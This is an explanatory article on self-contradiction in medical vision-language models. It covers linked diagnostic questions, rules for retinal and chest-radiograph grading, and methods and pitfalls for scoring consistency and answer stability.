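# Whether medical vision-language models contradict their own diagnoses, and how diagnostic consistency is scored

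## What it means for a model to contradict its own diagnosis

A medical vision-language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes medical images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a doctor can give it a photograph of a retina and ask whether the eye is healthy. The model contradicts its own diagnosis when it names a disease, grade or category for an image and then gives another answer about the same image that cannot be true if the diagnosis is correct. Researchers look for these contradictions by asking the model several related questions about one image and comparing the answers.

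Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2022) give an example from diabetic eye disease in *Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging*. A model answered that a retinal photograph was healthy, but when asked about one region of the same photograph, it answered that the region contained hard exudates. According to *Association of serum lipid profile and other systemic risk factors*, these are complexes of fat-carrying proteins and immune cells that form where capillaries leak, and they are a hallmark of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The photographs in *Multimodal imaging features of non-proliferative and proliferative diabetic retinopathy* show them as yellowish-white patches with clear boundaries. The eye in the example was in fact healthy, so a test that checked only the diagnosis would have marked the model correct.

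### Models that answer questions about medical images

According to Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026) in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, vision-language models that write text have three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model generates a reply from the converted image and the user's text. LLaVA-Med, an influential early example, joined an existing image encoder to a language model with about seven billion parameters. Its developers first trained only the connector, then trained the connector and the language model together on GPT-4-generated dialogues about medical images.

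This design does not guarantee that two replies will agree. Each question starts a new computation, and the model has access to an earlier answer only if the user's software includes it in the new input as text.

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about a given image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed it for everyday pictures and released about 760,000 questions on a quarter of a million images. For medicine, Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, had clinicians write questions that naturally occurred to them about a scan and supply the answers. A reference label is an answer that a test counts as correct. It may come from experts, as in the radiology dataset, or from a pathology report or a dataset's existing annotation.

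### Four properties that share the name consistency

A model contradicts its own diagnosis mainly by giving an incompatible answer to a linked question, which is another question about the same image whose answer the diagnosis limits. A consistency rule states which answers are compatible with which diagnoses. For example, "Are there hard exudates in this region?" is a linked question for the diagnosis "healthy", and the rule allows only "no". The same test works on ordinary pictures. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that answers "red" when asked for the color of a balloon and "no" when asked whether the balloon is red.

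Other researchers use "consistency" to mean agreement between a diagnosis and its rationale, the model's explanation of its answer. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, gave two models the same mammogram and asked for a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The reference label was category 0, meaning the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging. InternVL3-8B chose category 0 and was marked correct, but its rationale contradicted that answer by describing a normal breast, which is category 1. MedGemma-4B also described a normal breast and was marked wrong for choosing category 1, although its answer matched its rationale.

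In a third usage, a model is inconsistent if rewording a question changes its answer. An example is giving different answers to "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Can pleural effusion be identified?" for the same chest radiograph. *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) introduced a set of 144,000 questions with such variations and found that medical models' answers fluctuated significantly. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which an answer changes when only the wording or presentation does. Rewording differs from linking because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a paraphrase keeps the same correct answer, while another question about the same fact can have a different one.

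Finally, a model may change its answer when a tester reorders the images or the answer options. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four models brain scans from 90 patients. Each patient had either a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which spreads there from elsewhere in the body. On one type of scan, MedGemma-27B changed its answer for 48.9 percent of patients when the slices came in reverse order and for 67.8 percent when the two diagnoses swapped places in the prompt. On another type, GPT-5.4 changed 5.6 percent of its answers with each reordering.

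These other properties affect how to interpret a contradiction between a diagnosis and a linked answer. Suppose a model answers "glioblastoma" when the prompt lists that label first and "metastasis" when the prompt lists it second. Whether a linked answer that fits only one of the two counts as a contradiction then depends on the label order, and the apparent contradiction may reflect an unstable diagnosis rather than two conflicting judgments. A rationale can also help with interpretation. If a model grades an eye as diseased, answers that there are no exudates, and cites hemorrhages as the reason for its grade, it may have used the wrong medical criterion while reporting the picture coherently. The rationale is only a clue, though, because Nam and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations reflected how the models reached their answers or were rationalizations after the fact.

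### The origin of main questions and sub-questions

The practice of checking a difficult answer against simpler ones began with everyday photographs. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) separated perception questions, which a viewer can answer by looking, from reasoning questions, which also require knowledge. For example, the reasoning question "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" depends on the perception question "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" They hired online workers to write the perception questions needed to answer each reasoning question, and collected about 238,000. The reasoning question is the main question, and the perception questions are its sub-questions.

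Another check tested whether the sub-questions carried enough information. A majority of workers answered 89.3 percent of the main questions correctly when they saw the sub-questions and their answers but no picture, compared with 52 percent when they saw neither the picture nor the sub-questions.

Selvaraju and colleagues then tested Pythia, a leading model of 2018. When it got the main question right, it got the sub-question wrong about 28 percent of the time. That figure is now only of historical interest, and not every such error was necessarily a contradiction. As they acknowledged, a model could judge a banana ripe from its black spots and still get the question about its color wrong.

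Apparent contradictions are harder to explain away in medical grading, because the definition of a grade often names the findings it requires. The 2022 study by Tascon-Morales and colleagues was the first medical use of the scheme. Their main question asked for the grade of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, and their sub-questions asked whether hard exudates were present in the whole image, in the central area or in a marked region. The grade depends on where exudates lie, so the answers constrain each other. Their model was a small network that picked from a fixed list of answers, so its scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

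The same design is still used to test newer models. *Measuring and Improving Complex-Atomic Answer Consistency in Endoscopic VQA* (Liu, Zhao and Yue, 2026) applies it to 11 vision-language models, including GPT-5.5, with images from inside the digestive tract. The paper calls the main question "complex" and the sub-questions "atomic". In one example, a model is asked whether an image contains both a colored box and visible text. It answers that both are present, but when asked only about the text, it answers "no".

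### Being consistent and being right

Two answers can agree with each other and both be wrong, so a definition of contradiction should not depend on a reference label. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) defines it this way. It treats each question and its answer as a statement that is true or false. For example, "What is the color of the horse? White" implies "Is the horse brown? No". In the paper's notation, (q₁, a₁) → (q₂, a₂) means that if a₁ is the true answer to q₁, then a₂ must be the true answer to q₂. A model is inconsistent if it answers a₁ to q₁ and something other than a₂ to q₂, whatever the true answers are.

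So correctness and consistency can combine in four ways. The table shows them for a retinal photograph with the reference label "healthy", on a grading scale where every grade of macular edema requires hard exudates.

| Stated diagnosis | "Are there hard exudates?" | Diagnosis against the reference label | Diagnosis against the linked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | No | Right | Consistent |
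| Healthy | Yes | Right | Contradictory |
| Macular edema | Yes | Wrong | Consistent |
| Macular edema | No | Wrong | Contradictory |

Several measures with "consistency" in their names do not separate these cases. Ray and colleagues define consistency as freedom from contradiction, but their "perfect consistency" score counts a set of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly. A model that wrongly reports both macular edema and exudates would fail, although it has not contradicted itself. Selvaraju and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, look for wrong sub-answers only where the main answer is right. Their inconsistency figures therefore leave out a model that wrongly diagnoses macular edema and then denies the exudates, although it does contradict itself. Both kinds of score are useful, but they measure errors rather than contradictions. The 2023 paper criticizes the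 earlier definitions on this point.

When there are more than two categories, a model's answer and its rationale can both miss the reference label and still disagree with each other. Nam and colleagues sorted replies by whether the answer and the category implied by the rationale each matched the reference label. On BI-RADS categories, both were wrong in 56 to 92 percent of the replies they could sort, depending on the model. They describe these replies as coherent, but their sorting rule does not fully establish that the answer and rationale agreed.

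A wrong answer about an image is often called a hallucination. Here, the term means a statement about the image that is false or that the image does not support. For example, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced a heart tracing with a blank placeholder, and several models confidently described abnormalities in it. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest radiographs, also counts findings that a model omits as hallucinations.

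If the consistency rule is sound, two contradictory answers cannot both be true, so every contradiction contains at least one hallucination. The contradiction does not show which answer is false. Consistent answers can also be hallucinated, because a model can invent a disease and then invent every finding that the disease would produce.

A model can also avoid contradiction by ignoring the image. A model that answers "healthy" for every retina and "no" to every question about exudates will never contradict itself, but it lacks image reliance because its answers do not depend on the image. Testers check for image reliance by removing the image or replacing it with another. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, call an answer image-reliant if it changes when the image is removed. They tested LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, on 732 questions about chest radiographs. Rewording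 changed its answer in only 1.5 percent of cases, but 98.5 percent of its answers were both stable under rewording and the same without the image.

This test can be too harsh on a single case, since a model may examine the image and still give the answer it would have guessed anyway. Swapping in an image with the opposite label is a stricter test and easier to interpret. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. One model answered yes whatever the image. Four others did use the image, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same after the swap and so became wrong.

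### Why a contradiction matters to a clinician

A clinician using such a model on a new patient has no reference label but can ask the model more questions. The 2022 study by Tascon-Morales and colleagues describes this as one of the technology's attractions, because doctors can probe a prediction with "subtle differentiating questions" and so build trust in it. The answers to those questions often decide treatment. According to *Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* (2026), grading and treatment of retinal disease depend on whether lesions fall within particular zones of the retina, so a doctor who receives a grade has good reason to ask where the lesions are.

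If a model's answers conflict, the patient's care may depend on which question the doctor asks. For example, a model might say that a retina is healthy but also that exudates are present. A doctor who asks only whether the retina is healthy may send the patient home, while one who asks only about exudates may order further tests. Neither would notice the contradiction without asking both questions. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about endoscopy, where a correct answer to a compound question can hide an unreliable reading of the image.

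A doctor who notices that the model's two answers conflict can tell without a reference label that at least one is wrong, but has to go back to the image to find out which. Agreement is harder to use, because the model could give the same pair of answers by reading the image correctly, by making up a consistent account, or by tending to answer "no".

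## Writing linked questions and the rules for a contradiction

Before testing a model for contradictions, a tester has to decide what to ask about each image besides the diagnosis, and which answers each diagnosis rules out. The tester can start with the definition of a diagnosis and list the findings it requires or forbids. The tester then turns each finding into a question with a short answer and writes down which answers are compatible with the diagnosis. Every diagnosis the model might give needs such a list, even one that is wrong for the image.

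### Three types of rule

Tascon-Morales and colleagues (2023) treat a question and its answer together as a single statement. Under this definition, three relations between statements can produce a contradiction.

Two statements are equivalent if each is true exactly when the other is. If a scale defines grade 0 as no hard exudates, then "grade 0" is equivalent to answering "no" to "Are there any hard exudates in this image?"

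In a one-way implication, the first statement cannot be true without the second, but the second can be true alone. For example, "atelectasis in both lungs" (the collapse of part of each lung) implies "atelectasis in the left lung", but the reverse does not hold because the right lung may be normal.

Two statements are mutually exclusive if they cannot both be true, though both may be false. "The heart is of normal size" and "the heart is moderately enlarged" are mutually exclusive, and both are false for a slightly enlarged heart. The 2023 paper has no separate category for this relation, but a tester can rewrite it as an implication, in which "moderately enlarged" implies the answer "no" to "Is the heart of normal size?"

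Two statements can be true or false in four combinations. A one-way implication or a mutual exclusion rules out one of them, while an equivalence rules out two. A tester who mistakes an implication for an equivalence will count some compatible answers as contradictions. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chest radiographs. Pneumonia usually appears as an opacity, a pale area in the lung, but "no pneumonia" does not imply "no opacity", since other conditions also cause opacities.

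### A worked example: grading macular edema

The 2022 study by Tascon-Morales and colleagues used a scale with three grades of diabetic macular edema. Grade 0 means the photograph shows no hard exudates. The other two grades depend on a circle around the fovea, the center of sharp vision. The circle's radius equals the diameter of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Grade 1 means the photograph shows exudates, but only outside the circle, and grade 2 means at least some lie inside it. The table shows which answers to the study's three linked questions are consistent with each grade. Here "macula" means the area inside the circle, and "this region" is a circular area that can be anywhere on the retina.

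| Stated grade | "Are there hard exudates in this image?" | "Are there hard exudates in the macula?" | "Are there hard exudates in this region?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No if the region lies entirely inside the circle; otherwise yes or no |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes if the region contains the whole circle; otherwise yes or no |

The questions about the whole image and the macula are strict tests of consistency, because only three of the twelve possible combinations of answers are free of contradiction. The twelve combinations come from three grades and two yes-or-no answers.

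The region question is a much weaker test, because grades 1 and 2 usually don't determine its answer. If a model gives grade 1 and then answers "no" about a region near the edge of the retina that does contain exudates, the answer is wrong but doesn't contradict the grade, because grade 1 requires only that there are exudates somewhere outside the circle. If the tester asked about a set of regions that together covered all of the retina outside the circle, and the model answered "no" for each one, those answers together would contradict grade 1.

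One of the 2022 paper's examples shows the difference. A model correctly gave grade 2, then answered "no" when asked whether there were exudates in a region centered on the fovea but smaller than the circle. The paper marks this answer as inconsistent. The answer was wrong according to the reference label, but both answers could have been true if the exudates were between the region and the edge of the circle. The model also answered "yes" about another region centered on the fovea. If that region was the smaller of the two, the two region answers contradict each other whatever the grade, because any exudates in the smaller region are also in the larger one.

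The word "macula" can also cause false contradictions. The English screening program's grading definitions, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2025), define the macula as a circle that reaches from the fovea to the near edge of the optic disc. In a normal eye, this circle is wider than the one in the table. A model that uses this definition could be right both to give grade 1 and to report exudates in the macula. To prevent this, the tester can state the radius in the question or mark the circle on the image. Tascon-Morales and colleagues instead blacked out everything outside the region. This makes the region clear, but the model no longer sees the whole image it graded, so a conflict may come from the missing surroundings.

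### Three sources of rules

Official grading definitions are the most direct source of rules, because they already link grades to findings. In the English program, graders record the features they see and software works out the grade. NHS England's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (2025) defines an exudate within one disc diameter of the center of the fovea as grade M1 (referable maculopathy). A model contradicts itself if it reports such an exudate but answers "M0" (no maculopathy).

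Testers need to work from the text of the grading guidance, because some definitions differ from what general medical knowledge would suggest. Cotton wool spots are pale patches caused by a local loss of blood supply, and diabetic retinopathy can produce them. Yet under the English guidance, an eye with only cotton wool spots is R0, "no retinopathy". A tester relying on general medical knowledge might count "no retinopathy" and "cotton wool spots are present" as a contradiction when both answers are correct.

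The rules also hold only for the scheme they come from. An eye with one small exudate three disc diameters from the fovea is grade 1 on the 2022 study's scale, so "grade 0" would contradict "there are exudates". The same eye has no maculopathy under the English rules or under NHS Scotland's *Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading Scheme 2021 v4.0* (2021), which considers only the area within two disc diameters. The question should therefore name the scale and preferably include its definitions.

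Without a named grading scale, "macular edema" and "no hard exudates" are not contradictory, because the macula can be swollen without exudates. NHS Scotland's *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* explains that graders use exudates and hemorrhages as substitute signs because screening photographs often cannot show the swelling itself.

A tester can also build a main question from simpler questions with annotated answers. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the developers of Kvasir-VQA-x1, a set of about 160,000 questions on 6,500 endoscopy images, merged one to three simple questions and used a language model to rewrite the result in clinical language. If the main question asks whether A and B are both present, answering "yes" is equivalent to answering "yes" to both parts, so the rule needs no medical knowledge. Because rewriting can change the meaning, Liu and colleagues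 kept only questions whose combined annotation agreed with the annotations of the parts.

These rules are reliable, but they test less than rules based on a diagnosis. They check whether a model answers a question the same way alone and as part of a larger question, not whether its findings fit a disease. A main question built from one simple question is little more than a rewording of it, as when "How many polyps are present in the gastrointestinal tract shown?" is paired with "How many polyps are in the image?" The main suite of Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 12,000 main questions with one or two parts each and 15,736 parts in total, so 8,264 of the main questions (69 percent) have only one part.

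The third option is to have a language model infer the rules. In their 2023 paper, Tascon-Morales and colleagues did this for questions about everyday photographs with BERT, an early language model. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it further on 2,000 pairs of questions and answers that people had labeled. They turned each yes-or-no question and its answer into a sentence, so that "Is it winter? Yes" became "It is winter". They then used the model to check each pair of sentences in both orders, and counted the pair as unrelated if neither sentence implied the other.

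The model identified the relation correctly for 78.67 percent of pairs. Always choosing the most common relation would have scored about 60 percent if the test pairs had the same mix as the training pairs. Negations were one source of error, a concern in medicine because radiologists often describe what is absent. The study did not test inference on medical questions, since its macular edema data already came with annotated implications.

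Later results on medical text were similar. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of radiology sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-4o was right on 77.5 percent of the pairs, and a specialized model on 80 percent. Newer models probably do better, but even a few false rules can distort a contradiction rate. Missing a true implication only removes a question from the test, while adding a false one makes compatible answers count as contradictions. It is therefore safer to have a language model suggest rules and a clinician approve them.

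### Links that are only probable

Many findings are very common in a disease without being part of its definition. Rabaey and colleagues mapped 14 common chest radiograph diagnoses to the findings that usually accompany them. They included a link only if radiologists agreed that the finding was present in more than 80 percent of cases. They used the links to fill in findings that radiologists had left out of their reports, and a high probability is a reasonable standard for that purpose.

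A link that holds in most patients is not enough to establish a contradiction. If a finding accompanies a disease in 85 percent of patients, a model that correctly reports the disease and the absence of the finding would break the rule in the other 15 percent. Chains of links are even less reliable. The map leads from congestive heart failure to pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), then to consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and then to opacity. If each of the three links held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would hold only 51 percent of the time. The links also depend on the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's position, so a rule that holds for a standing patient may fail for one lying down.

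When Rabaey and colleagues applied the links to 1,473 reports, an added finding disagreed with the original report in about 0.9 percent of cases, either about whether the finding was present or about how certain it was. This low rate is weaker support for the links than it seems, because a conflict can appear only if the radiologist mentioned the finding.

Probable links can still be useful if the tester reports them separately. A model that often diagnoses heart failure while describing a normal-sized heart may have a problem, but no single case proves it.

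### Unmentioned findings

A model that writes a free-text report may name a disease without mentioning a finding the disease requires. Researchers treat these omissions in different ways. *RadFlag* (2024), a method for detecting hallucinations, counts a report that does not mention the bones as supporting the statement that they are normal, because radiologists commonly leave out normal findings. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) compares reports with an image classifier's scores. When the classifier gives a finding a high score, the paper puts reports that omit the finding in the same error category as reports that deny it.

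Both choices suit checking a report, but neither shows that a model has contradicted itself, because leaving out a finding is not the same as denying it. A tester can avoid this problem by asking about each finding directly and counting only explicit answers.

Reference labels taken from reports have the same weakness. For one set of chest radiographs, Lotfinia and colleagues used labels with four values: present, absent, uncertain and not mentioned. For some findings, they counted uncertain cases as absent. Anyone who checks rules against such labels needs to know about these decisions.

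### Gaps and overlaps in grading schemes

Official definitions can also be faulty. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) examined four published texts for grading diabetic eye disease: the English definitions of 2025, an Italian guideline of 2015, and the 2003 and 2017 versions of the international scale. Rovai and Rovai turned each text into formal rules and had a computer apply them to about 1.4 billion possible combinations of findings. Where the wording was ambiguous, they tried every reading they thought the text allowed.

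The English text has no retinopathy grade for an eye whose only abnormality is a hard exudate. R0 requires no features of retinopathy, and R1 counts an exudate only if other features are present. A model that describes such an eye correctly will break a rule whichever of these grades it chooses. Such eyes are rare, making up 5 of the 757 eyes in one annotated set of photographs.

A gap in the 2017 international scale matters more for macular edema. "No edema" requires that the macula have neither swelling nor exudates, but both edema grades require swelling, so an eye with exudates in the macula and no swelling has no grade. Rovai and Rovai could check 60 photographs in one retinal dataset. All 60 fall into this gap if the retina was not swollen, but none necessarily does if swelling was possible, and a color photograph cannot settle whether the retina was swollen. The 2003 version does not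 have this gap, because it accepts either swelling or exudates as evidence of edema. A tester therefore cannot convert rules for one version into rules for the other just by renaming the grades.

Overlapping categories cause the opposite problem. In the Italian guideline, an eye with a single microaneurysm (a small bulge in a capillary wall) away from the fovea fits both mild and moderate retinopathy. A rule that treats the two categories as mutually exclusive would be false for that eye.

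Language models may hide these faults when they apply a grading text. Rovai and Rovai gave several models descriptions of eyes that no category covered and told them to apply the text exactly as written. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next assigned a grade to 12 of 13 such eyes, although the correct answer was "none". Claude Opus 5.5 answered "none" for all 13, but it chose only one category in 6 of the 27 cases where two or more applied. A language model that drafts consistency rules could fill gaps in the same way without flagging them. The tester can leave out the affected images, allow "no grade applies" as an answer, or add an explicit instruction to the prompt, such as "grade a lone exudate as R1", and change the rules to match.

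### Having clinicians check the rules

Rabaey and colleagues had a radiologist and an AI researcher draft their links from standard textbooks. A second radiologist and an oncologist then reviewed the draft, and the group settled the final version by consensus. This process can catch many errors, but it does not measure how often clinicians working separately would have agreed.

At least two clinicians should judge each contradiction rule independently, before they see any of the model's answers. The most useful question to ask them is whether they can think of a patient for whom both answers would be true. If any of them can, the rule describes a tendency and does not belong in the contradiction rate. The clinicians need the exact wording of both questions, the grading scale, the type of image and, for rules from an official text, the relevant passage. When Rovai and Rovai linked each of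 their rules to a quotation, they found errors in their earlier version, including three rows of the Italian table.

The tester can then check the rules against the reference labels, which should never conflict with a rule if both are correct. Rovai and Rovai found two photographs whose edema grade contradicted the exudates that experts had outlined in the *Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD)*, one of the sources for the 2022 macular edema questions. A clinician should look at any image with such a conflict, since either the label or the rule may be wrong. Finding no conflicts gives a rule only limited support, because the dataset may not include the rare patients who are exceptions to it.

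### Handling hedged answers

Models may also answer that pneumonia is "possible" or that an effusion "cannot be excluded". Clinicians hedge too, much more often for some findings than for others. In the reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, 48.7 percent of statements about pneumonia were tentative, compared with 1.2 percent of those about pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). In *CheXthought* (2026), clinicians wrote out their reasoning as they read chest radiographs, and they used uncertain language 78.1 percent of the time for pneumonia and 47.7 percent of the time for pneumothorax.

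Researchers have scored hedged answers, which are neither "yes" nor "no", in different ways. Liu and colleagues mark noncommittal answers as wrong, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but would create false contradictions. Cheng and colleagues count uncertain wording as an inconsistency if the image classifier gives the finding a high score, but they describe this as a convention of their test, not a clinical rule.

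The simplest solution is to offer "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as answers. "Cannot tell" is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or marks the case as uncertain. An abstention breaks no rule, so the tester should exclude answer pairs containing one from the contradiction rate and report the number excluded for each finding. Otherwise, a model could appear consistent by abstaining on every difficult question.

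If a model gives probabilities, the rules become limits on those probabilities. When a diagnosis A strictly implies a finding B, the probability of A must not exceed that of B, so P(A) ≤ P(B). For two mutually exclusive statements, P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1, and for equivalent ones, P(A) = P(B). A model that gives grade 2 macular edema a probability of 80 percent and exudates in the macula a probability of 30 percent has therefore contradicted itself, although it is certain of neither.

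Converting words into probabilities is less reliable. Rabaey and colleagues had language models rank 42 hedging phrases by how certain they sounded, then asked six clinicians to compare 50 pairs. The clinicians agreed with the ranking on 66 to 86 percent of the pairs. Two radiologists assigned an average probability of 84 percent to "most likely", the highest-ranked phrase, and 17 percent to "less likely", the lowest. A tester could reasonably count "most likely grade 2" and "exudates in the macula are less likely" as a contradiction, but phrases closer together in the ranking are too imprecise for that.

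## Asking the questions and measuring how stable the diagnosis is

Once the rules are settled, the tester can ask the model the diagnosis question and the linked questions. How the tester asks them affects the number of contradictions, even with the same model and images, and can also change the diagnosis.

### Separate sessions or one conversation

If each question has its own session, the model receives only the image and that question, so a contradiction means that two separate readings of the image disagree. In one conversation, the model also receives its earlier diagnosis with the next question. It can then make its answer fit that diagnosis without using the image again, so a single conversation will probably produce fewer contradictions.

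*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It examined 14,400 discussions of medical cases, some involving images, in which several AI agents could read each other's answers. Agents repeated their initial views in 98.42 percent of cases, but in 18.53 percent a view contradicted one from an earlier round. An AI auditor made these judgments and tended to report more failures than human experts did. Seeing earlier answers seems to encourage agents to repeat their views but not to guarantee consistency.

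A tester can also ask for all the answers in one reply. In their brain scan study, Khoramfar and colleagues asked for the diagnosis, the slices showing the lesion and the side of the brain it was on, in that order. Because a language model generates text from beginning to end, the later answers can depend on the diagnosis.

Question order matters in both of these shared formats, but it has no effect when the questions are asked in separate sessions. A model asked for the diagnosis first may adjust the findings to fit it, while a model asked for the findings first may derive the diagnosis from them, much as the English screening software derives a grade from recorded features. A tester can use each order for a random half of the images and compare the results.

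Contradiction rates are better measured in separate sessions, where the model can't copy its own earlier diagnosis. A study can also ask the questions again in a single conversation, which is closer to how a clinician would use a chatbot, but it should report the two rates separately.

### Fixed options and the "No consolidation" problem

Free-text answers are closer to how people ordinarily use these models, but someone has to interpret them. Fixed options are easier to score, although their wording can cause errors.

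In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models which of three listed findings was present on a chest radiograph. The options were a finding that was present (such as "Consolidation"), its negation ("No consolidation") and a different finding. On 235 of these questions, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each chose the negation 153 times (65 percent). MedGemma-27B chose it 105 times, GPT-4o 25 times and LLaVA-Med never.

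Suppose a model chooses "No consolidation" here but answers "yes" when asked separately whether there is consolidation. The two answers literally contradict each other, but the model may have identified the right finding and picked the wrong wording, since "No consolidation" is an odd reply to a question about which finding is present.

To test this, Fang and colleagues asked 210 of the questions again with no negated option. Accuracy rose from 30 to 57 percent for MedGemma-4B, from 30 to 46 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 51 to 61 percent for MedGemma-27B. The negated wording therefore seems to have caused many of these models' errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62 to 46 percent, possibly because two wrong findings had replaced the negated option and the original third option.

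The opposite question asks which finding is absent, and the way it is scored can create a false contradiction. If a model chooses "No edema", the answer probably means that there is no edema, but the benchmark counts it as a contradiction because the required answer is "Edema". This happened on 42 to 504 of 507 questions, depending on the model.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. On the first test, it reduced the number of times MedGemma-4B chose the negated option from 153 to 122, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's count fell to 57. But on the question about absent findings, LLaVA-Med's count rose from 42 to 446. Because reasoning instructions can change the answers, a tester should use the same ones for the diagnosis and the linked questions. Asking about one finding at a time, with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as the options, avoids the negated wording.

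### Sampling settings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses among them. At temperature zero, it always chooses the most probable one, so repeating a question usually gives the same answer.

Setting the temperature to zero makes results easier to reproduce but can hide uncertainty. A model that gives "glioblastoma" a probability of 51 percent and "metastasis" 49 percent will look stable at temperature zero, even though a small change in wording could reverse its answer. With random sampling, it would give each diagnosis about half the time. The tester can do one run at temperature zero and another at the setting clinicians will use.

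Some commercial models also let users choose how much the model reasons before answering, and the effect on stability is hard to predict. When saillab (2026), a research group at the University of New Haven, tested models with reworded questions, Claude Opus 5 changed 9.3 percent of its answers on American radiographs with reasoning off and 7.9 percent with it on. On Vietnamese radiographs, it changed 10.6 percent with reasoning off and 13.5 percent with it on.

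### Extracting answers and handling refusals

A program that converts replies into "yes" or "no" can create contradictions by misreading them. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded questions about chest radiographs, gives the example "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", which a program that looked only at the first word would record as a pneumothorax. The benchmark's own program searched for words such as "present" and "absent". It excluded replies that indicated both yes and no, along with hedges, refusals and answers to a different question. In total, it excluded 3.2 to 8.7 percent of replies, depending on the model.

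A limit on reply length can also cut off answers. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and in saillab's test it sometimes reached the limit before giving a "yes" or "no". Only 90.2 percent of its replies about the American images were readable. If the model reasons longest about difficult cases, excluding the unfinished replies will make it look more stable than it is. The tester should raise the limit, keep the raw replies and have a person check a sample of the extracted answers.

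The flip rate depends on how the tester counts refusals. Khoramfar and colleagues counted any change between a diagnosis and "UNSURE" as a flip, while Sadanandan and Behzadan left refusals out. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated some of their results both ways. When they swapped in another patient's radiograph, the rates differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points depending on whether they counted a switch from a correct answer to a non-answer as a change. The choice matters more for a model that often abstains, so a tester should report changes between two diagnoses separately from changes to or from an abstention.

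### Why the diagnosis needs repeating

Suppose a model always reports exudates in the macula but grades the same retina as 0 in half of its sessions and as 2 in the other half. A single comparison then has an even chance of showing a contradiction. The model may apply the grading rule correctly whenever it detects exudates, but fail to detect them reliably when asked for a grade.

The tester should ask the diagnosis question several times in identical wording before comparing the answers with anything else, and then ask it in different words. The identical repeats measure random variation. Variation across the reworded questions includes both this randomness and any effect of the phrasing.

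saillab's results show why both are needed. The group repeated about 500 questions from each of three radiograph collections with GPT-5-mini, using the same image and wording. It had chosen these questions for their difficulty, so the rates don't represent ordinary questions.

| Radiographs | Answers changed on an identical repeat | Answers changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| American (MIMIC-CXR) | 7.5% | 11.2% |
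| Spanish (PadChest) | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Vietnamese (VinDr-CXR) | 3.0% | 5.1% |

On the Spanish images, rewording the question had little measurable effect beyond ordinary variation. On the American images, repeating the same question changed the diagnosis about two-thirds as often as rewording it did. saillab ran identical repeats only for GPT-5-mini, so it is not known how much of the other models' flip rates comes from chance.

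A model's answer probabilities, where available, can help identify unstable answers without many repeats. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used them to predict which answers would flip after rewording. When one flipped answer and one unflipped answer were picked at random, the model was more uncertain about the flipped answer about 82 or 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. These predictions can help a tester decide which images to repeat most often, but they are too imprecise to replace the repeats.

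### Rewording tests on chest radiographs

The version of PSF-Med described in the paper contains 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it classified as having the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible chest radiograph. This rule excludes pairs such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?", because answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second is consistent.

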